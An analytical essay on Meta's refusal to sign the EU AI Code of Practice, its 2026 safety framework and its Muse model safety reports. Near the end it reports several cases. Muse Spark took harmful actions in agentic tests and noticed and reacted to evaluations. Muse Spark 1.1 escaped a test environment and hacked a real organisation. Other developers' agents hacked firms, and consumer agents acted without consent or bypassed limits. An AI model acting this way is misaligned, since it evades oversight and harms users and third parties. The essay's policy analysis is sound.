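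If Meta had signed the safety chapter, the security commitment might not have required anything of it for Muse Spark Open, even before publication. The commitment has an exception for models weaker than one already available for download. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models with open weights, so the exception would apply if that ranking reflects the models' capabilities. Under the rest of the chapter, Meta would still have had to assess the model's risks, arrange an external evaluation or justify not doing so, and send the AI Office a Model Report.

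### What Meta was planning in July 2025

Meta's releases in 2026 cannot show what it intended a year earlier. Two pieces of evidence come from much closer to the refusal.

On 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan's post, the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's largest open model in development, in favour of a closed one. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. On 30 July, Zuckerberg published a letter about what he called personal superintelligence, in which he said he wanted to share its benefits widely but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

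Both suggest that Meta's leaders had doubts about open release at about the time they refused to sign the Code, though neither amounts to a decision to close the flagship models. Zuckerberg's letter was more a change of emphasis than a new policy, because Meta had already accepted in its framework in February that some models might be too dangerous to release. Still, it would be surprising if Meta's leaders had refused mainly to protect a practice that they were thinking of giving up for their best models.

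Probably the most plausible form of the open-release explanation is that Meta might have avoided commitments on safeguards because it had not yet decided which models it would publish. But signatories can leave the Code whenever they like, so Meta could have signed, kept its next models closed and withdrawn if it later wanted to publish one that could not meet the terms. Withdrawing in public would have been embarrassing, however, and a company might reasonably prefer never to sign.

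The closed launch of Muse Spark helps test whether open weights were the only obstacle to signing. If they were, Meta's objection should have become much weaker in April 2026, yet it did not sign. The test is only partial because a signature would also have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta still offered for download, and the further open models Zuckerberg had promised. By October Meta had again published a large model, so a company that cared about open release could again say that the chapter was an obstacle.

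Meta's return to open weights also does not show that it was defending a principle all along. Zuckerberg aimed his essay largely at Washington and competition with China, and Patience sees the strategy as a way to reach hardware that Meta does not control. These good commercial reasons to publish some models and keep others closed would apply whether or not the Code existed.

Meta may have refused to sign in July 2025 partly to protect open release, and the rules on safeguards gave it some grounds for concern. That motive does not explain why Meta also refused the transparency and copyright chapters, and it is a weaker reason for staying out now that Meta's best model is closed. Meta did not name a measure in the final Code that open weights cannot meet, and doing so would have made this explanation much stronger. The closest it came was Kaplan's complaint about open-source models in February,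 which he did not repeat in July.

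## What other AI developers did with the same Code

Every developer of general-purpose models had the same text in July 2025, and most of Meta's large Western competitors signed it, including some that shared Kaplan's complaints. If the Code were as legally unsound as he suggested, other companies with good lawyers should have hesitated too.

### Who signed

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported the first list of 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21. Six are well-known developers of large models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The other 15 are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission notes separately that xAI signed only the safety chapter.

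The Commission's list of signatories grew from 26 names to 28 by April 2026, with Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA among the additions. It had shrunk by August, when eight of the original 26 were gone, including Cyber Institute, Humane Technology and Lawise, although AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes, but it publishes names only with the signatory's consent, so a missing name does not necessarily mean that a signatory withdrew. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, and every large company among the original 26 is still listed.

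Most of these companies are of little use as comparisons for Meta, because the safety chapter was written for only 5 to 15 developers. A company without a systemic-risk model can also sign the chapter, but it then chooses which of its models to cover. The useful comparisons are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still missing in September 2026, as were Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which make the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The absence of several of the strongest open-model developers gives some support to the open-release explanation. But these developers are all Chinese, and their reasons for not signing may have more to do with that than with releasing open weights.

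### What the companies said

Mistral committed to the Code first, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, a day after the Code came out, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act barely a week earlier, so it evidently saw no contradiction between wanting the law delayed and using the Code to comply with it.

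In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code. Most of the statement is about business. OpenAI describes EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. Signing was an easy way to begin the campaign it announces to build data centres and work with European governments.

Anthropic announced on 21 July, three days after Meta's refusal, that it would sign. It said that the safety frameworks required by the Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and asked for rules flexible enough to change with the technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on the day Meta refused that his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Two weeks later, Microsoft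 was on the first list of signatories.

Google came closest to agreeing with Meta. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and names three concerns: departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google did not cite particular measures either, but anyone who knows the Code can guess which ones it meant. It still signed the full Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

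xAI used Kaplan's own word. In the statement quoted by Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it called the copyright provisions "over-reach" and other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". But it said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, which is the longest and most demanding of the three.

Amazon and Google DeepMind signed the Code, although their safety rules ranked below Meta's in the review by Stelling and colleagues. xAI also signed, although it had just released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised. If Meta refused because complying would take too much work, these companies had at least as much reason to refuse. They may have been more willing to do the work, or less worried about failing to do it.

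Several signatories, including OpenAI and Mistral, also publish the weights of some of their models. On 5 August 2025, days after the first list of signatories came out, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The release is only weak evidence that the Code is workable for open-weight developers, because the safety chapter probably placed no duties on either model. The larger one uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual formula it would reach the systemic-risk threshold only after training on more than 300 trillion tokens, about eight times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Mistral is a closer comparison because open models are central to its business, though it could also expect some goodwill in Brussels as Europe's best-known AI developer.

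### Signing by chapter

xAI signed the safety chapter and left the other two. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, planned to do the reverse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that it would endorse only the transparency and copyright chapters, because it had moved from frontier models to AI services for businesses. The Commission's list does not mark this limit, so it may conceal other partial signatures.

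Meta signed none of the Code's three chapters, so an objection to any single chapter is not enough to explain its refusal. It could have followed xAI if it had objected only to the copyright chapter, or Aleph Alpha if it had objected only to the safety duties or their effect on open weights.

One reply is that Meta did not know on 18 July that it could sign only part of the Code. Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, interviewed the MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi five days before the refusal. Bertuzzi expected the Commission to allow partial signing only as a last resort, because a chapter would lose its significance if all the main developers skipped it. This reply no longer applied after 31 July, when xAI announced its decision to sign only part of the Code.

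Meta may also have objected to the Code as a whole. Kaplan's remark about Europe's "wrong path" suggests a political objection, that the Commission should not be steering AI development through codes of practice. If Meta held that view, it would have gained little by endorsing only two of the Code's three chapters.

Meta may also have been concerned about appearances. If it had signed only the transparency and copyright chapters, news coverage would have focused on the safety chapter it left out. Aleph Alpha could sign only those two without embarrassment because it no longer built frontier models. By refusing all three, Meta could present its decision as a stand against overregulation. A company that mainly wanted to avoid the safety duties might therefore have refused the whole Code, so Meta's refusal to sign the other two chapters is weaker evidence against that motive than it first appears.

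Finally, signing was probably worth less to Meta than to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Those companies sell AI services to businesses, which like a supplier to be on good terms with its regulator. In July 2025, Meta gave its models away, earned its money from advertising, and did not license Llama 4 to Europeans.

If this was the main reason, Meta should become more willing to sign as it starts to sell its models. Muse Spark entered the EU market in April 2026, and Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September. But Muse Wonder, which Meta sells to developers, came out only in October, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

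### One refusal among eight companies

The seven signatures show that developers with large legal departments and a lot to lose were willing to accept at least the safety chapter, but not that they thought the Code stayed within the Act. *What a grace period for AI companies means* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the lenient first year for signatories as a strategic incentive, which the Commission at first denied offering. A company could have fully agreed with Kaplan's post and still signed to get that leniency.

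The seven decisions were not independent either. Bertuzzi thinks the grace period may have helped win over OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which put pressure on the rest to follow or "put a target on their back". Once a few large developers had signed, refusal became more conspicuous, so each later signature is weaker evidence of what the company thought of the text.

Because there is only one refusal to explain, almost any trait peculiar to Meta could explain it, including its advertising business, its free models or its chief executive's temperament. Google is the closest comparison. It also relies on advertising, runs huge platforms that the EU regulates, trains frontier models and publishes the weights of some smaller ones, but it signed the full Code. However, Google also sells its models through a large cloud business, so the comparison can't rule out that Meta simply had less to gain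 from signing.

### Copyright lawsuits

Meta had a reason unrelated to safety to be careful about copyright. In 2023 a group of authors sued it in California for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. A judge ruled in Meta's favour on 25 June 2025, about three weeks before the refusal, but largely because the authors had failed to make the right arguments. A claim that Meta had illegally shared the books while downloading them was still open. French publishers and authors had also sued Meta in Paris in March 2025.

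A company in this position may not want to make public promises about how it collects data. Opposing lawyers could quote the copyright chapter as a description of what a responsible developer does and ask why Meta had not done these things earlier. They could also use any later breach against Meta.

Disclosure was a related worry. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that even a summary of training data could invite lawsuits from rightsholders and investigations by data protection authorities. American rightsholders were also watching, because they had trouble proving that developers had used their work. But the Act requires this summary from every provider, whether or not it signs the Code, and Meta has since published one.

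Anthropic's example counts against this explanation, because it signed the Code even though its position in court was arguably worse than Meta's. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* points out that Anthropic backed the Code while music publishers were suing it over song lyrics. In June, a judge had also ruled that fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, did not cover the library of pirated books Anthropic had kept.

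Lawyers can disagree about the legal risks of the Code's copyright chapter, so copyright may well have been one of Meta's reasons for not signing. If it had been the only reason, Meta would have signed just the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did.

### The conflict between Washington and Brussels

Meta was already in a wider fight with the Commission, which would enforce the Act. The Commission had fined Meta €798 million in November 2024 over Facebook's classified-ads service, and €200 million in April 2025 for how it asked users to consent to personalised advertising. In January 2025 Zuckerberg had said that Europe's laws made it hard to build anything innovative there, and that Meta would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments.

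The American government also opposed EU regulation of AI. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance attacked it at a summit in Paris in February. Meta refused to sign the Code nine days before the EU and the United States reached a trade deal. After the deal, the US commerce secretary left open further talks about what he called Europe's "attack on our tech companies". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration also accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

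Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that some in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success". A large company that wanted to weaken EU digital rules could therefore do more by refusing publicly than by refusing quietly. Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* asks why Meta made a fuss about declining something it had no obligation to sign. Apple and Nvidia, which also develop AI models, are missing from the list of signatories too, and few people noticed.

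This explains the manner of Meta's refusal better than the refusal itself. The other American developers had the same government's support and still signed, including Google, which the Commission has fined billions of euros, far more than it has fined Meta. The timing does not fit perfectly either. Kaplan called the Code unworkable a week before Vance's speech in Paris, and Meta had stayed out of the AI Pact, a voluntary EU scheme for early compliance, in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft joined that scheme, according to *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact*.

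Meta later signed the code for AI-generated content, which also suggests that its refusal to sign the general-purpose Code was not part of a general dispute with Brussels. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the AI-generated content code too, but not xAI, which, like Meta, had called the general-purpose Code overreach.

In September 2026 Meta also signed a safety commitment at the White House, with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Zuckerberg drafted the plan himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

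Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU Code but held back from the American commitment, while Meta did the opposite. Politics is one explanation. Another is that the American commitment is only morally binding, while a signatory of the EU Code must send its risk assessments to a regulator that can fine it. By 2026 Meta was willing to endorse independent audits in principle, which makes it less likely that it refused to sign the Code because of outside scrutiny as such.

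## Meta's safety rules and its position in Europe since the refusal

Nearly nine months after refusing to sign the Code, Meta replaced its safety rules with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026. It launched Muse Spark the next day. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the old one. That description fits most of the framework, and some of the additions closely resemble the chapter Meta had rejected. But Meta also relaxed some of its rules, as its change log shows.

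### What changed in April 2026

In 2025 a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that it would be a material factor in the outcome. A model is critical if this could happen while Meta is still developing it, for instance because someone steals the weights. It is also critical if it could uniquely enable a scenario once deployed and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta has also broadened its definition of "uniquely enable", which used to require that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model" and now requires only that the model be "an essential controlling factor".

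More models can now reach the upper risk levels, but the consequences are milder. For high-risk models, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". This changes little, because the 2025 rules already allowed Meta to release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. For critical models, "stop" became "develop with mitigations", which does loosen the rules. In 2025 Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical model's risk, "we will stop development". The new table of thresholds lets development continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A later passage is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new version is probably still safer overall, because the old critical threshold was so high that it might never have applied to any model.

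Meta also partly closed a loophole that let a competitor's release make Meta's own model look less dangerous. An outcome still has to be "net new" to be included, but Meta now asks whether people could cause it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's chatbot no longer counts as an existing tool. But the control group in uplift studies still has access to existing AI models, so a dangerous model could still seem to add little.

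Meta now treats loss of control as a third area of risk. It tests whether a model can do long technical tasks alone, recognise when it is being evaluated, and evade monitoring. It also tests how inclined the model is to deceive. Meta lists nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that controls machines such as drones, as emerging areas that it is studying but does not yet measure.

Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk have replaced the unnamed leadership team, and they now assign the risk level and decide on deployment. This makes it clear who is answerable for a bad decision, but Meta's checks have little independence because Wang leads the lab that builds the models and the director works under him. An internal governance team reviews risk management periodically, and the board oversees compliance.

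Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, covering the risks, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment. It will publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave. It says it has an incident response programme and is developing a confidential channel for employees to report breaches of the framework.

### The numerical criteria

The 2025 framework had no numerical thresholds. The new one has several, although Meta presents some as examples that it may revise.

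For cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower if its "pass@10" score, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, is below 75% in every category. This threshold is sensitive, because a model that solves a challenge only 13% of the time would reach 75% if its tries are independent. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alerts.

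For biology, Meta uses BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous research and pathogens. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when users try standard ways of getting around safeguards. A model could therefore meet the 40% requirement even if most of these attempts succeed. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater.

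The criteria for loss of control are the weakest. A model must score at least 40% on MASK, which measures how often models stay honest under pressure, so it could lie in more than half of the cases and still pass. It is also allowed to take harmful actions up to 50% of the time on the Agentic Misalignment test. Meta's Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%. Meta published the limit on the day it launched Muse Spark and may have chosen it with the model's score in mind, though there is no proof of this.

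### How close the framework came to the safety chapter

The 2025 framework fell short somewhere on all ten of the chapter's commitments. Meta has since narrowed most of those gaps.

| Commitment | What Meta added in 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Yearly reviews and a change log | An unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| 2. Risk identification | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological risks are only under study |
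| 3. Risk analysis | Much more detail on testing | Independent evaluators by default |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Some numerical criteria | An explicit safety margin and forecasts of future risk levels |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Tests against attackers who can retrain an open model | Fixed criteria for most risks |
| 6. Security mitigations | Baseline controls for all frontier models | A statement of which attackers the security must stop |
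| 7. Model Report | Public preparedness reports | A full report to the AI Office by a fixed date |
| 8. Responsibilities | Named officers and internal reviews | A clear separation between building models and checking them |
| 9. Serious incidents | An incident response programme | Deadlines and a named authority to report to |
| 10. Documentation | Published reasons for each change to the framework | A period for keeping records |

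Meta's clause on reviews is the closest match to the Code. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to assess its framework when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been "materially undermined", or every 12 months, "whichever is sooner". Meta's clause contains all three phrases, covers both adequacy and adherence, and uses the same 12-month period, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

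Meta left out the parts that would open the review to outside scrutiny, such as recording breaches and giving the AI Office the updated text. It promises only to publish the new version and justify the changes.

Meta's framework still omits harmful manipulation, even from its list of emerging areas. Meta says it uses other processes to deal with harms that unfold gradually, but one of the framework's emerging loss-of-control scenarios is a gradual erosion of human oversight as people come to rely on AI. The framework does cover large-scale fraud, and Meta tests its models' skill at social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), but these are only a small part of what the Code means by manipulation.

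Meta also set its own computation threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Any model that Meta trains with at least that many operations automatically counts as frontier AI. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, about as many as estimated for Llama 4 Behemoth, would be at five times the EU threshold. The law would presume that it poses systemic risk, and Meta would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. But the model would be at half of Meta's threshold, so Meta's framework would cover it only if it were capable enough.

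A new model would be capable enough to need a preparedness report under Meta's rules if it seemed likely to surpass Meta's existing models, or the most advanced ones, in a dangerous area. It would also be capable enough if it matched a model that Meta had already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta found this of Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, so an equally capable successor would be covered. A weaker model, perhaps a cheap one for WhatsApp, might need no report under Meta's rules but would still need a full evaluation under the Act. Meta could not rely on the framework as its alternative means of compliance for that model.

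### Why Meta rewrote its rules

Meta's explanation is that more capable models need stronger protection. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why much of the framework is phrased in legal language, some of which comes almost word for word from a California law.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

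| Subject | SB 53 | Meta's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | At least 10^26 operations, described in nearly the same words, or high capability |
| Reviews | At least once a year, with reasons for material changes published within 30 days | At least once a year, with reasons published in a "timely" update |
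| Risks from internal use | Summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summaries go to "relevant authorities", as appropriate |
| Employees' concerns | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reports | An anonymous channel, with regular updates to the person who reports |
| Redactions in public documents | Allowed for trade secrets and some other reasons, with an explanation | Allowed for trade secrets or as the law permits, with an explanation |
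| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report critical incidents "as appropriate" |

Both texts also refer to a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which gave Meta a legal reason to add that area. Meta is based in California and could not opt out of the law, so SB 53 is probably the main reason for the new disclosures and the figure of 10^26. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because Meta's change log has no entry for January, when the law took effect. Perhaps Meta had no model above the threshold then, or it met the new duties in a separate document.

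The review clause's language about adequacy and adherence comes from the Code, however, so California law cannot explain it. Meta also promises its risk director sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources", and the Code lists the same kinds of resources. Meta's report on Muse Spark uses two terms from EU law, writing of "systemic risks" of theft and of "post-market monitoring". Borrowing the Code's wording would make it easier for Meta to produce the gap analysis that the Commission suggests. But Meta could have taken the wording from METR's public-domain example or another company's framework, so the match does not prove that its lawyers worked directly from the Code.

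Industry practice probably had the most influence on the tests themselves, as neither law required these particular ones. Other developers had been testing for loss of control for some time, and OpenAI had published a model spec in 2024. Meta had also recruited people who did this kind of work. Wang came from Scale AI, a data company that helped create MASK. Scale AI also worked on PropensityBench, which tests how models behave in high-stakes situations. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* says Meta used PropensityBench on Muse Spark.

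Within a year of refusing to sign the Code, Meta revised its safety rules to include much of what the Code's safety chapter requires. This is evidence against the idea that Meta simply wanted to do less safety work. But much of that work had become compulsory in the meantime, and Meta kept most of the discretion it would have lost by signing. The phrase "as appropriate" appears repeatedly in its rules where the Code and SB 53 set a deadline or name an authority.

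### What the Muse safety reports contain

Meta's first preparedness report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, shows how the company applies the new rules. It has more than 150 pages and is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. Meta's launch-day announcement already refers to the report, so an earlier version may have existed. A signatory that had first sent the AI Office an interim version would have met the Code's deadline with this date, because the Code allows 15 business days after release and 28 April was 14 business days after.

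Meta's own teams did most of the testing, with help from several outside organisations.

**Chemical and biological risks.** Meta tested Muse Spark on steps where an attacker might get stuck when making or using a weapon, and experts wrote the scoring rules. A version without refusal training gave answers rated at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. An unnamed open-weight model did about as well, with such answers on 8, 9 and 12 tasks respectively. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued that attackers already had equivalent help. It still rated Muse Spark high risk, which is the best evidence that the new test made a practical difference.

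Meta then added safeguards and tested them. Its assistant, Meta AI, refused 98% of the harmful BioTIER prompts, and over 90% under each of five standard attacks. By Meta's measurements, GPT-5.4 (about 75%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 60%) would have fallen short of the 80% criterion. The comparison favors Meta, though, because Meta tested the other models through their developer interfaces, without the extra protections of a consumer app.

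**Cybersecurity.** Muse Spark solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten attempts it would almost certainly have crossed the 75% threshold in at least one category, so Meta had to run the harder tests. The model completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines, and Meta rated its risk as moderate. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar result. In Irregular's tests, the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not carry out a full attack.

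**Loss of control.** Meta also rated this risk moderate or lower, mainly because Muse Spark could not work independently for long enough or pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's tests, the model's output mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2% of those from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. The model's good scores for honesty are therefore less reassuring. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation appear credible.

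Much of this would belong in a Model Report under the Code. Meta explains its risk ratings, gives results and comparisons, describes safeguards and security, and names the officers who approved the release. It also admits weaknesses, including that persistent jailbreakers succeeded more often against its model than against GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. It withholds some details of its biological safeguards to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible in a public document. A signatory's Model Report would include those details, along with test samples and development plans. Outsiders cannot know whether Meta has sent the AI Office any of this material.

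It is also hard to judge whether the outside testing meets the Code's standard of independence, although Apollo Research and Irregular clearly did more than advise Meta's own team. In its framework, Meta still promises to use external experts only "where appropriate", so it could do without them next time.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that a variant with longer reasoning and several cooperating agents stayed at the same risk levels. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, records a rise in the model's first-attempt Cybench score to 93%, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity before safeguards. It released the model with extra protections and, for the first time, let outside developers build on it. The rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, so a 50% limit on that test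 now looks far too generous.

Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had gained access to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into a real organisation's systems on its own. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter asking Zuckerberg about Meta's containment and monitoring, and about its decisions to reduce safeguards during tests. According to Osmonbekov (2026), Meta was the third major developer to report such behaviour, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

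The incident exposed a gap in Meta's framework, which lists the failure to contain a model among the emerging loss-of-control risks that Meta studies but does not yet measure. A moderate rating for loss of control therefore gave little indication of whether a test environment would contain a model. Meta's rules require it to update a preparedness report promptly after a major incident that materially changes its risk assessment.

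Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, is the strongest test of its promise to publish these reports. Constantin reported that Meta released it in October without published benchmarks, although the company said it matched ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work.

### Meta's standing since enforcement began

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes this as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Llama 3.1 405B need not comply until August 2027, but Muse Spark entered the EU market in April 2026 and has no grace period. If Muse Spark has systemic risk, Meta needs alternative adequate means of compliance for it now.

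Meta could build that case from material it has published, including the framework, the safety reports and its summary of training data. It does not present the framework as a way of complying with the AI Act, and mentions neither the Act nor the AI Office in it. A proper case would explain how Meta fulfils each duty in Article 55. Meta could have sent the Commission such a document through the confidential channel for companies outside the Code.

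The hacking incident would have been an early reason for contact between Meta and the AI Office. Meta is not bound by the Code's five-day reporting deadline, and would first have to decide whether the attack counted as a serious incident. It is not publicly known whether Meta told the AI Office about the attack.

The Commission's first known inquiries under these rules concern two companies that signed the Code. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal proceedings that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before release.

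Signing the code evidently does not prevent the Commission from making inquiries after a serious incident, and it was never meant to. The value of the possible leniency over fines will remain unknown until the Commission fines a signatory. The inquiries make it harder to argue that Meta took a large risk by not signing. Meta had disclosed a similar incident, yet no AI Act proceedings against it had become public by early December. That could be because its incident was smaller, with one known victim, or because the AI Office is questioning Meta in private. Four months is also a short time to judge the regulator.

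Meta's public disputes with the Commission are about its social networks. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The case is relevant to Meta's AI models because the Digital Services Act, like the AI Act, requires the company to assess its own risks. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scams, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. If the final decision confirms this, the AI Office will have a reason to look closely at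 any risk assessment that Meta designs for itself.

Four days later, Meta launched its personal AI agent, also called Muse, in the EU. The agent can book trips, shop and carry out other tasks for its user. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) covered its first release in early September, so Europeans waited about three months. The examples in Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) include a ski weekend in the French Alps and gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets, and do not suggest that Meta is retreating from the European market.

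Meta had told the Commission about the launch in advance, according to Κωστάκη's (2026) report for the Cyprus News Agency, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. The Commission's confirmation was not an approval, and a new product is not the same as a new model under the Act. The agent does make assessing the underlying models more demanding, since they can now act in people's accounts as well as answer questions. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a user whose agent sold his belongings on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup at his home without his fully realising he had allowed it. It also cites a Reuters investigation which found that agents had worked around technical limits to read encrypted messages in other apps without explicit permission. A signatory would have to look for such problems after release and revise its Model Report if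 they changed the risk. Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own monitoring serves the same purpose.
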